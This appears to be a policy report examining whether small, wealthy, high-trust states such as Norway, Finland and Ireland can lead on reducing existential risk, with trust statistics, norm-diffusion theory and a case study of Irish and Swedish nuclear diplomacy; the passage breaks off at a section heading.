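# Can small, wealthy, high-trust states lead on reducing existential risk?

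## What the question means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity's long-term prospects would never recover. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Most discussion of reducing these risks concerns great powers and large companies, because they own most of the weapons, power plants and computers that the dangers come from. Some people think that small, wealthy countries with well-regarded institutions, such as Norway, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore and New Zealand, can do far more than their size suggests. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as a risk, a small state and leading.

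### The risks and who controls them

Permanently losing human control of an AI system would be an existential catastrophe, since no later generation could undo it. The fourteenth-century Black Death killed an enormous share of the people then alive, but later generations recovered, so it was a global catastrophe and not an existential one.

The lower boundary of catastrophic risk is a matter of convention. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count any risk that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, use the same threshold but concede that it is arbitrary. They also report a rival proposal of a quarter of the population, combined with severe disruption of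 systems such as food supply. Even the upper estimate of 20 million deaths from Covid-19 is only about 0.25 per cent of humanity, and the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza is 5.4 per cent, so both fall below either threshold. Much of what small states have done in this area concerns harms well under these thresholds, most clearly landmines. That work is relevant to catastrophic risk only if its methods can be applied to larger dangers.

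Control over the main dangers is concentrated, though unevenly. The United States and Russia hold roughly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons, and Sundaram and Mani note that the decision to use any nuclear weapon rests with the governments and armed forces of the states that have them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many countries contribute to extreme climate change, but China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of emissions. Norway contributes as a large exporter of oil and gas.

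Engineered pandemics fit this pattern least well. Universities, firms and state laboratories in dozens of countries, including small, rich ones, have the skills and equipment to alter pathogens. Danish and Singaporean regulators have direct authority over some of the places where an accident could start such a pandemic, whereas no small state has authority over an American missile silo.

### Which states, and what kind of trust

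In this report, a small state is a country of about eleven million people or fewer that cannot impose outcomes on great powers. A wealthy state has a GDP per head of about $50,000 or more, compared with a world average of about $14,000. In a high-trust state, most people say in surveys that they trust other people, public institutions, or both.

The population and GDP figures in the table are rounded estimates for 2025. GDP is at market exchange rates, and the world total is about 117 trillion dollars. Trust is harder to tabulate, because pollsters ask about it in different ways. The most recent Nordic figures come from *Trust in Society* (2026), for which the polling company Verian asked roughly a thousand adults in each of four countries whether they trust their fellow human beings in everyday life. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart use an older and stricter question,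 in which people choose between "most people can be trusted" and needing to be very careful. The table rounds those results to the nearest five points.

The best comparison of trust in government is *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It counts people as trusting their government if they answer 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD did not survey Singapore, so Singapore's figure comes from the 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman.

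| Country | Population (million) | GDP (US$ billion) | Share of world GDP | Trust fellow human beings, 2026 (%) | "Most people can be trusted", 2017–22 (%) | Trust national government, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5.6 | 520 | 0.4% | 85 | 70 | 57 |
| Finland | 5.6 | 310 | 0.3% | 79 | 70 | 47 (in 2023) |
| Sweden | 10.6 | 660 | 0.6% | 82 | 65 | no majority |
| Denmark | 6.0 | 460 | 0.4% | 86 | 75 | no majority |
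| Iceland | 0.4 | 40 | 0.03% | – | 60 | 59 |
| Switzerland | 9.1 | 1,000 | 0.9% | – | 60 | 62 |
| Austria | 9.2 | 570 | 0.5% | – | 50 | no majority |
| Ireland | 5.5 | 710 | 0.6% | – | – | no majority |
| Singapore | 6.1 | 570 | 0.5% | – | 35 | about 75 (Edelman) |
| New Zealand | 5.3 | 260 | 0.2% | – | 55 | about 50 |

Together the ten have roughly 63 million people and produce a little over 4 per cent of world output, about as much as Germany. Ireland inflates the total because foreign companies book large profits there. In *Nordic Synthesis*, written with defence planners from all five Nordic countries, Isacsson (2024) likens the combined Nordic economy to that of a Group of Ten member and urges the five to get past "small-state mentalities". But combined size helps only when countries act together, and the paper also notes friction among the Nordic countries over refugees in 2015 and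 later over Covid-19.

The trust columns show that trust in national government varies among the Nordic countries. Of the ten countries in the table, only Norway, Iceland and Switzerland are among the eight where the OECD found that a majority had high or moderately high trust in their national government. Mexico is also among the eight, though hardly anyone has it in mind when speaking of high-trust societies. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world* reports that 53 per cent of Mexicans trust their government, which puts Mexico ahead of Denmark, Sweden and Finland. This comparison needs some caution because the Mexican survey covered only towns and cities and used face-to-face interviews, while most of the others ran online.

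Trust in government also changes quickly. In Finland it fell by 14 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, to 47 per cent (OECD 2024), and has stayed near that level since. Most Finns still trust one another, but 79 per cent think social trust has weakened over the past few years. Only 12 per cent told Verian that their government adds to trust in the country, compared with 67 per cent who said this of the Defence Forces.

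People also often distinguish between the politicians in office and the officials who serve them. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) puts trust in the New Zealand public service at 62 per cent, 12 points above trust in central government; in Finland the gap is 16 points. Trust in officials may be more useful for work that has to outlast several cabinets, such as keeping a stockpile or funding an institute. Trust also varies between groups. New Zealanders who feel they belong to a group that suffers discrimination are 24 points less likely to trust the government than those who do not, the widest such gap in the survey.

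Singapore is the clearest case of a country where people trust the government much more than they trust each other. Only about a third of its people say that most people can be trusted, roughly half the Nordic level, while about three-quarters trust the government. The second figure may be somewhat inflated, because Edelman's poll tends to produce high scores in countries where openly criticizing the government is risky. Even after a large downward correction, Singapore qualifies as a high-trust state through its institutions alone. It is therefore useful for testing which kind of trust matters. If a small country needs trust among strangers to take on distant risks, Singapore should do worse at it than Norway or Denmark, and if a capable and accepted government is enough, it should do about as well. Neither figure measures how much other governments trust a state, which probably matters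 most for a host or mediator.

### Four ways to lead

"Lead" can refer to several activities that require different strengths. For example, a state can start a negotiation by drafting a text, inviting other countries and hosting the talks. This takes diplomatic effort more than money. It gives the state a say over the agenda and the wording, but not over whether powerful countries sign.

A state can pay for something that markets and larger governments neglect. Wealth directly helps it do this, and even a small country can provide a large share of the funding when the total is small.

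Supplying knowledge also depends on scale. Sundaram and Mani found only 455 documents on "existential risk" up to 2024 in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and American and British authors account for almost two-thirds of the recent literature. In a field this small, a single well-funded institute is noticeable. But its knowledge influences events only if somebody with authority uses it, which the institute seldom controls.

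Finally, a state can set an example at home and hope for policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others by imitation, learning, pressure or shared rules. Political scientists use the term norm entrepreneur for an actor that promotes a new standard of acceptable conduct and recruits others to it. A state in that role usually has to both set the example and start the negotiation, because a government will struggle to persuade others to give up a weapon it keeps.

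Disputes about small states often fail to distinguish these activities. One person points to money Norway has given, another replies that Norway cannot make the United States or China do anything, and both are correct.

### Output, effect and what would have happened anyway

Treaties, funds and summit declarations are outputs. They matter if they reduce risk, which depends on the conduct of whoever controls the hazard. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a large output because it bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. But it has no agreed means of checking that its parties comply, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining it. By contrast, production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell under the ozone treaties, and satellite data suggest that the ozone hole has begun to shrink. Rhodes and Kemp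 attribute this success to the Montreal Protocol's enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty.

Nobody can measure existential risk the way scientists measured ozone, because a century without a catastrophe looks the same whether the odds were one in six or one in six thousand. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk for this century at one in six, with unaligned AI at one in ten and engineered pandemics at one in thirty. Sundaram and Mani record critics' objection that these probabilities are subjective and too loosely tied to the evidence. Nobody could use such estimates to show that a Norwegian grant had lowered the total risk. Evidence of effect therefore has to come from intermediate results, such as a state dismantling warheads, a vaccine being ready sooner, or a company changing how it tests its products.

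A small state may claim credit for a real effect that would mostly have happened without it. Its counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had it not acted. Suppose a government gives 100 million dollars to a fund of one billion, and other donors would have covered 80 million of that anyway. Its counterfactual contribution is then 20 million, a fiftieth of the fund, although it paid a tenth. A state's counterfactual contribution can also be larger than what it paid. If the government's early pledge persuaded the other donors to join, it may account for most of the billion. A state that brings a treaty forward by five years also adds five years of whatever protection the treaty gives, even if someone else would eventually have proposed it.

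Nobody can observe what would have happened without a small state's involvement, so judgements about whether it made a difference rest on indirect evidence. This includes whether other sponsors were waiting, whether the great powers already had their own draft, and how similar proposals fared without a small state's support. Memoirs and ministry websites are poor sources for this because they rarely discuss whether someone else would have done the same work.

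### How thinly the world governs these risks

The widest survey of existing rules is a 2019 mapping by Rhodes and Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. It lists the treaties, organisations and expert networks that deal with each hazard, from nuclear war to super-volcanoes. International law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without firm means of enforcement. Rhodes and Kemp found little or nothing that covers solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight. No central body has the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or even to look out for them. The United Nations office for disaster risk works mainly on natural disasters of ordinary size, and a 2012 campaign for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed.

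The mapping is out of date on AI. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp called the development of human-level machine intelligence ungoverned. Since then, the European Union has passed a law on AI, and several governments have opened institutes to test frontier models. But in May 2025, Sundaram and Mani still named AI as a notable gap.

Asteroid defence may be the best-run area of existential risk reduction. In late January 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered a month earlier, had a more than one per cent chance of hitting the Earth. An international warning network alerted governments and organised further observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. The task suited cooperation unusually well because no country gains from an asteroid impact.

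Small states could help fill some of these gaps but not others. Where hardly anyone is working, a modest initiative may be the only one. A rich country can also afford to staff the growing number of forums in which, as Rhodes and Kemp observe, poorer states struggle to take part. But Rhodes and Kemp find that the most common weakness of existing treaties is a lack of enforcement, and a country of five million people cannot enforce them. Safety from catastrophe is also a global public good, so every country is tempted to free ride by enjoying it without contributing.

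### The choice of cases

This report tests the claim against eight cases: nuclear arms control, humanitarian disarmament, epidemic vaccines, national preparedness, research institutes, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, diplomatic hosting on AI, and the call by Finland and Norway in September 2026 for control of frontier AI. Together they include all four ways to lead and involve nuclear, biological and AI risk. No case is about climate change; the closest topic is the ozone layer, which is discussed with Sweden's institutes. Some cases have decades of results, but the Finnish and Norwegian call is too recent to have any.

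The cases in this report were chosen partly because they are famous. Historians remember a diplomatic initiative when a treaty follows, while one that dies in committee leaves little more than a file in a foreign ministry. Any list of what small states have done for global safety will therefore contain too many successes, and nobody knows how many attempts there were. The cases can show how influence worked and where it fell short, but not how likely the next attempt is to succeed. In a less celebrated effort, Austria has pressed for years for a treaty on autonomous weapons, with wide support in the United Nations General Assembly, but no treaty exists.

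## Why size might not decide influence, and why it might

The fullest case for small countries comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good with limited money or time. Most of its political work has gone into the United States and Britain. Some of its Nordic members think this neglects smaller, well-governed countries, where a campaigner may get more done. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, takes a more guarded version of this view in its *Longtermist institutional reform report*. By April 2023 the idea was familiar enough for Haydn Belfield to give a talk at an effective altruism conference on whether the Nordic countries are "world-leaders" in reducing existential risk, as CSER, his research centre at Cambridge, records.

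The case for small-state influence has five premises. Decision-makers in small countries are easier to reach, their civil services can carry out what ministers decide, other governments respect them, policies spread from respected countries, and several small countries can try the same thing at once. All five are plausible, but the case depends most on the premise that policies spread from respected countries.

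### Access and administration

Norway has about 33,000 people per member of parliament, while the United States has about 780,000 per member of the House of Representatives. Iceland's parliament has only 63 members. People in a political class this small tend to know one another, so an advocate with a few good contacts can reach most of those who matter. Founders Pledge adds that small policy networks have less competition, and that newcomers may quickly reach influential positions.

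But everyone has this easy access, including an industry that wants to avoid regulation, and it helps only with matters the minister controls. Nordic ministries already employ capable planners with large budgets, so outside advocates may have little to add except on neglected subjects. Founders Pledge accepts part of this objection, saying that how much anyone can achieve in a country depends on whether people able to do good work already live there.

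The premise about administration has stronger evidence. The Nordic countries score at or above the 90th percentile on most of the World Bank's governance indicators, such as government effectiveness and control of corruption. When a policy fails in a badly run state, it is hard to tell whether the policy or the administration was at fault. A policy failure in Denmark is easier to interpret, and the country's strong welfare system limits the harm to people who depended on the policy.

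Critics reply that a policy may succeed in Denmark because Danes trust one another and their officials are honest, and then fail elsewhere. Supporters answer that it makes sense to test ideas where conditions are best before trying them in harder places, as investors do with new firms. This is reasonable, but it makes Danish results more useful for ruling ideas out than for recommending them. If a policy fails under the best conditions, Brazil can probably drop it, but if it succeeds, Brazil will still not know much about whether it would work there.

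Founders Pledge also considers small countries safer to work in, because a mistake by a less powerful government does less damage. But having less power also limits how much good a success can do directly, so any further benefit has to come through other governments.

### Reputation and imitation

Small states can seldom pressure other governments into adopting a policy, so their policies spread mostly through learning and imitation. Their reputation should help with both. Four of the nine secretaries-general of the United Nations have come from countries with fewer than 11 million people: Norway, Sweden, Austria and Portugal. This shows that the great powers, any of which can veto a candidate, find such people acceptable. It is weaker evidence of influence, since a great power may prefer a candidate whose country cannot threaten it.

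Direct evidence of imitation tends to come from places that have a lot in common. Septiono and colleagues (2019) studied smoke-free policies in 510 Indonesian districts, of which 143 adopted one between 2004 and 2015. The odds of adoption were about twice as high where an adjacent district already had such a policy. Neighbouring districts also resemble each other, so some of this pattern may not be copying. Even if all of it was copying, the finding supports a common objection to the small-country case, that American officials are more likely to copy California than Norway.

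The objection is weaker for subjects that California cannot legislate on, such as arms control. Civil servants preparing a major policy often ask what other countries have done. But they want evidence of results, so they will adopt a policing method that cut burglary last year more readily than a reform whose benefits may appear in a century. Founders Pledge lists new government bodies concerned with the future in the United Kingdom and two small states, Finland and Singapore, as recent successes. The list does not show whether any of these countries copied another, and nobody has shown that such bodies lower the risk of catastrophe.

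### How norms spread

Scholars of small states make a related argument that concerns standards of conduct more than domestic policies. Ingebritsen (2002), in *Norm Entrepreneurs*, describes the five Nordic countries as militarily weak and economically dependent states that deliberately promote new norms in environmental politics, conflict resolution and aid. She calls their ability to offer other states an alternative model of how to behave "social power". Her later book, *Scandinavia in World Politics* (2006), argues that the region has both the legitimacy and the domestic political attributes for this role. The three fields she lists in the article do not include weapons of mass destruction, so her argument would need to be extended to cover existential risk.

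The standard account of the process, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs draw attention to a problem, name it and persuade a few governments to act. They need an organisation to work from, such as a campaign group or a UN agency. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, for example, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention.

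Once enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Governments now join faster, often without much demand at home, because they want to look legitimate, conform or be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage, which fits the case for small states well. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at 1930, when twenty states, about a third of those that existed then, had adopted women's suffrage. That was more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. Another 48 countries followed in the next twenty years.

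Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement. New Zealand's example may have helped British and American campaigners, but their campaigns were still necessary. A small state that wants to start a norm about AI or pathogens therefore probably needs allies inside large countries.

States also don't count equally towards the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose fails without it, and their example is a country that produces the weapon the norm restricts. Counting the governments that support a norm is misleading when two of them account for nearly all the hazard. A hundred countries without advanced AI companies could agree on a rule for training frontier models without changing how anyone trains them. Finnemore and Sikkink also acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that nobody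 can yet predict where one lies.

### A small and a large country compared

A simple formula shows how much the expected value of a policy campaign depends on diffusion. That value is the chance of adoption, times the sum of the policy's direct effect and its effect through diffusion, divided by the campaign's cost. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a campaign for a safety rule in a small country costs $1 million and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the rule's direct effect would be one unit of risk reduction. In a large country the campaign costs $10 million and has a 5 per cent chance, but the direct effect is 60 times as large, roughly the ratio of the American economy to Norway's. If the large country adopts the rule, others follow, which adds another 30 units. Each million dollars spent there buys an expected 0.05 × 90 ÷ 10, or 0.45 units.

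If nobody copies the small country, a million dollars spent there buys 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1, or 0.2 units. It buys more if the small country's adoption of the rule raises the chance that the large country also adopts it, which would bring 90 units.

| Added chance that the large country follows | Small country, units per $1 million | Large country, units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
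| 0.5% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 1.4% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 1.10 | 0.45 |

On these assumptions, the small country is the better choice if its example adds more than about 1.4 percentage points to the large country's chance of adopting the rule. Existing research is not precise enough to distinguish an effect of half a point, which would favour the large country, from one of five points, which would favour the small one. If the small country's own chance of adopting the rule is 10 per cent instead of 20, the break-even point rises to almost 4 percentage points.

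For frontier AI, a small country without a leading developer may have no direct effect. That alone does not defeat the case for working there, since it raises the break-even point only from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Delay is a bigger problem, because if the large country needs fifteen years to follow and the danger arrives in five, the diffusion effect is also zero and the campaign achieves nothing. Founders Pledge therefore makes the value of working in small countries depend partly on how urgent the risks are, and supporters of the Nordic case have conceded that people worried about specific, urgent dangers may prefer to work in the countries that matter most.

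The fifth premise is that parallel attempts make a first success more likely. If five small countries each have an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent, at half the cost of the large campaign. The true figure is probably lower, because the Nordic governments watch each other and tend to reject proposals for the same reasons. Extra attempts also matter little unless a larger country eventually follows one of them.

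### The realist objection

Realists explain international politics mainly by the distribution of military and economic power. In their view, a government gives up a weapon, or accepts limits on one, when its own security calls for it. Willis notes that scholars of international relations have commonly regarded small states as weak, with a negligible impact on world affairs. Some definitions of a small state include this weakness. *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, which cites Robert Keohane's *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), defines a small state by its limited capacity to influence a great power's security interests or to defend itself against one.

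The realists' case seems strong when applied to existential risk. In 2021, the political scientist Nathan Sears identified the United States, Russia and China as the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity, according to the tribute *Nathan Sears*. Thomson argued in *Getting traction on great power risks*, a speech to an effective altruism conference, that reformers need to influence only a few key states to remove a huge part of the danger.

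Sears's list covers who could cause the catastrophe but leaves open who might persuade them to take precautions, and Thomson himself observed that nuclear powers have accepted restraints in bad times as well as good. Long, in *Small States, Great Power?*, argues that counting resources is a poor way to measure influence and describes three other sources. A small state can draw on its relationship with a great power, build a coalition, or use a particular asset of its own. Norway's savings and Geneva's meeting halls are such assets. The preference for coalitions also explains why small states like multilateral organisations, which, according to *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017), reduce the asymmetry of power between members.

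Another reply to the realist view is Petrova's argument that new norms can take off partly because great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states actively push for change. Petrova studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China opposed. These cases are good evidence that a treaty can come into being without great powers. It is less clear whether such a treaty can restrain them, and they have much more reason to keep nuclear missiles or advanced AI than landmines.

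The theory behind the objection is also open to doubt. In *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War*, Sweijs (2010) reviewed research that explains the stability of the international system by the number of great powers, and found no clear link between the two. But small powers may greatly affect the risk of a great war without leading anyone towards safety, as Serbia did in 1914.

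The realist objection is strongest where a few governments control the hazard and value it highly. It is weaker for laboratory safety or disease surveillance, where small states control some of the hazard themselves and no great power gains from an accident.

### What small allies can get

Keohane, sometimes cited only on the weakness of small states, also wrote "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971), which compares the United States to an elephant yoked to a team of lesser animals. James's *Influencing the United States* updates the article and sorts the allies' tactics into bargaining, lobbying, and political and institutional bonding. As NATO members, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Finland and Sweden can use these tactics. Lobbying can be indirect, as when Norway's foreign ministry reportedly funded a Washington research organisation in 2014 on the understanding that it would press American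 officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme.

Sceptics answer that allies mostly use such influence to obtain troops, weapons or trade terms for themselves. Asking a protector to limit its most valued weapons or technology is asking for much more, and a country that relies on American protection against Russia has reason to do so quietly or not at all. Switzerland, Austria and Ireland can speak more freely because they are outside NATO, but they also have fewer ways to be heard inside it. Allies therefore probably have the most influence over details, such as the wording of an agreement that the great power already wants.

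### Why small members underpay

Even a state with influence may prefer to leave the expense to others. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why large members of an alliance tend to pay a disproportionate share of its costs. Defence that deters an attack on one member protects all of them, whoever paid for it. Each government buys defence until another dollar would bring its own country less than a dollar of benefit. The largest country has the most to protect, so it buys the most. After that, an extra dollar of defence is worth less than a dollar to a small ally, so even an honest one buys little or nothing.

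The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* reports the counterargument that unequal shares in American alliances are a conscious choice rather than an inevitable result of the logic of collective goods. A protector may want its larger allies to keep modest militaries to preserve its influence over them. The argument is persuasive for alliances, but it does not apply well to vaccines or asteroid detection, where nobody gains much control by paying for everyone. Free-riding remains a problem there, and its size depends on the ratio of benefit to cost.

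To use illustrative numbers again, suppose a state has 0.5 per cent of world GDP and receives 0.5 per cent of the benefit of any global safety measure. If a measure costs $100 million and is worth $10 billion to the world, the state's share of the benefit is $50 million, so it will not pay for the measure alone, although the world would gain a hundred times the cost. If the measure is worth $50 billion, the state's share is $250 million and paying alone makes sense. The state gains from paying alone when the global benefit is more than 200 times the cost. For a country with a quarter of world GDP and a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is four times the cost.

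Some measures against catastrophe could plausibly meet the higher threshold. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and a measure lowers its probability by one percentage point, the expected benefit is $100 billion, of which the small state receives $500 million. On purely selfish grounds, it should be willing to spend up to that amount. But if it expects the United States to pay, waiting would cost it less. Its money is therefore most likely to matter where larger governments have overlooked a measure or cannot agree on it.

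A state is more likely to pay alone if its voters care even slightly about foreigners. Suppose they value a dollar of benefit to foreigners at one cent. The state's own 0.5 per cent and the discounted value of everyone else's share then come to about 1.5 per cent of the global benefit, so paying alone is worthwhile once the global benefit exceeds about 67 times the cost, rather than 200 times. Scandinavian countries give a lot of foreign aid relative to the size of their economies, which suggests that their voters do give foreigners some weight. A government may also gain in reputation or attract research jobs, and these private benefits make paying alone more likely.

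### Doubts about the Nordic role

Another objection is that the Nordic reputation is partly self-image and partly outdated. *Nordic Peace in Question* treats "Nordic peace" as identity and regional branding as well as policy. Critics quoted in nordics.info's *Internationalism and the Nordic countries* accuse Nordic governments of acting as a tiresome "moral conscience" with inflated foreign-policy agendas. The same article describes the region as less visible in world politics since the Cold War, but deeply influential in Europe's common foreign policy. If other governments see the reputation as vanity, they have less reason to follow the Nordic countries' lead.

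The article also contains a reply. It treats the services Nordic countries provide as indisputable and mentions the Yemen talks that Stockholm hosted in 2018. Visibility also varies with effort. According to *A Historical View on the Nordic "Peace Brand"*, Norway spent more than half a billion kroner in 2016 on peace processes in which it was a third party. Sweden, once known as the world's moral superpower, spent less and was less visible, and two scholars publicly urged its foreign minister to make a comeback. The two countries had similar reputations, wealth and levels of trust, so the difference seems to lie in what each government chose to do. The spending figures do not show how many wars ended sooner as a result.

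### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that small countries can lead would be a great power changing its conduct, with documents or testimony tracing the change to a small state's proposal.

Which countries sign a treaty also matters more than how many do. Realists expect bans to attract mainly countries that do not have the weapon. If a country that has it destroys its stocks, or stops using it while still refusing to sign, this supports the view of the scholars of norms. Similarly, if Sweden adopts a policy after Finland does, the reason may only be that the two countries are alike. Adoption in Brazil or Texas by officials who cite the Finnish results would be better evidence that the policy had spread.

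Free-riding theory predicts that a small state will cut its funding when a larger donor arrives, and favour projects that bring jobs or prestige home. An early pledge that draws in other donors and continues after they join would be evidence against the theory. In alliances, disagreements show how much influence a small state has. If it drops a proposal as soon as Washington objects, it has little independent influence over risks that arise in the United States.

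None of this would show that wealth or trust was responsible. To show that, one would have to compare the countries in this report with small states that are poorer or less trusting. If Costa Rica starts as many successful negotiations as Norway, wealth cannot be essential to that kind of leadership, although it may be essential for funding a vaccine.

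## Ireland, Sweden and Norway in nuclear arms control

Small states contributed to two of the main treaties on nuclear weapons. Ireland proposed the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Swedish and Norwegian seismologists prepared much of the monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but the test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until nine more governments ratify it, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

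### Aiken's four years at the General Assembly

In 1957 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, irritated Washington by proposing at the UN that foreign forces withdraw from central Europe. In September 1958 he turned to the spread of nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them then, and France was close to its first test. Aiken thought that general disarmament might take generations, but that governments could agree much sooner to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. He warned that a small state or a revolutionary group with a bomb could set off a world war.

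Aiken's first proposal, in October 1958, was tied to a pause in nuclear tests. While the pause lasted, the nuclear powers would not supply weapons to other countries, and other countries would not develop them. The US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and gave six reasons to oppose it, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The main difficulty was that the Irish wording threatened American plans for NATO. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US wanted to reassure its European allies by giving them a share in handling American nuclear weapons. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would endanger peace. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, including the Western-aligned ones, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

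The Assembly adopted fuller Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the 1960 text asked only for temporary and voluntary restraint. For 1961 Ireland wanted a permanent international agreement, and its diplomats showed drafts to both blocs in advance. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report by a member of the delegation, records that they moved inspection from the operative part of the text to the preamble to please the Soviet Union. It records that they also restored a ban on passing on the information needed to make weapons.

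The resolution's most important wording asked nuclear powers not to relinquish control of their weapons, which let the United States keep warheads in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. Ukraine's foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, complained that the text did not ban such deployments but still supported it. France was going to abstain, so the Irish suggested approving the resolution by acclamation, without a vote, and the Assembly did so on 4 December 1961. An Irish delegate who attended later described the result in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* as true unanimity, with no room for reservations, but Ronan's report shows that the procedure concealed France's reservation.

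### Whether the treaty needed Ireland

The resolution went to a disarmament committee in Geneva that the two superpowers co-chaired, and the treaty took almost seven more years. In the treaty's central exchange, which Aiken had proposed, nuclear states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons and other states promise not to acquire them. Ireland had also suggested, in an explanatory note to the United Nations, that the UN supervise peaceful nuclear work, a task the treaty gives to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear states added a promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, records that Ireland was the first country to sign, in honour of Aiken's role.

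The superpowers had strong reasons to want such a treaty. Moscow feared a West German bomb above all, and Washington had little to gain from new nuclear states that might drag it into a war. Both had raised the subject in their disarmament declarations before the Irish resolution passed. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made a treaty more urgent. The United States also gave up a plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow had strongly opposed. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts. Ireland left the details to them. Aiken believed that only the nuclear powers could build the agreement and that they shared an interest in doing so.

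Other countries would probably have raised the subject if Ireland had not. India's delegate pointed out in 1961 that his country had done so in 1956. Sweden proposed a rival resolution in 1961, asking under what conditions countries might promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or host another country's. Ireland could not ask countries to refuse the protection of a nuclear ally, so it declined to co-sponsor the resolution, which passed by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. In committee, the United States, Britain, France and most of their larger allies had voted against it, but Denmark, Norway, Iceland and Canada, also NATO members, had voted for it.

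Comparing the two resolutions shows Ireland's contribution better than its government's own account does. The Irish resolution won the support of both superpowers because its drafters knew what each could accept. It also left the dispute over American weapons in Europe unsettled, and the superpowers spent years of the later negotiations on it. Ireland therefore probably made a difference by getting the subject on the agenda early, in a form that both Washington and Moscow could use. American policy moved from opposition in 1958 to support in 1961, but this is weaker evidence of Irish persuasion than it seems, because John F. Kennedy had replaced Dwight Eisenhower as president and the Irish wording had moved towards the American position.

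Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 within about a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for some of the difference, as do American security guarantees to countries such as West Germany and Japan, but nobody can say how much is due to the treaty.

Ireland was not wealthy when Aiken ran his campaign. Its income per head was somewhere between half and two-thirds of Britain's, and about 400,000 more people left than arrived during the 1950s. A state therefore does not have to be wealthy to start a negotiation. Aiken needed four autumns in New York, a few capable diplomats, and a prime minister who defended him when the opposition said that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers. He also benefited from trust between governments, rather than among citizens. Ireland was outside NATO and had a history of resisting colonial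 rule, which appealed to African and Asian governments. Even Polish diplomats encouraged him, although Ireland was firmly anti-communist.

### Sweden's own bomb

Sweden proposed its 1961 resolution while its defence research institute was still doing work relevant to a Swedish nuclear weapon. The institute had begun studying nuclear weapons in 1945. By the late 1950s the country had uranium, reactor projects and a military leadership that wanted the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were split, and from the end of the decade the government officially allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack. That category was broad enough to include a good deal of work on weapon design. The programme wound down during the 1960s, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

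On one view, Sweden had a credibility that few other small states had, because it could have built a weapon and chose not to. It was asking others to do what it had done itself. Irish critics of Aiken had argued that Ireland, with no nuclear industry and no ambition to build weapons, had nothing at stake. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Sweden was closer to being a critical state, because a respected neutral that built nuclear weapons would have badly weakened the norm against acquiring them.

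But Sweden's reasons were partly practical. A bomb would have competed with aircraft and other conventional weapons for money, and many Swedish planners expected the United States to help in a war with the Soviet Union anyway. There is also little sign that the decision led other governments to accept later Swedish proposals. Ireland had given up nothing, and its 1961 resolution did better than Sweden's. The weapons programme's clearer legacy was technical skill, since the institute that had studied how to build a bomb also employed the scientists who worked out how to detect one.

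### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

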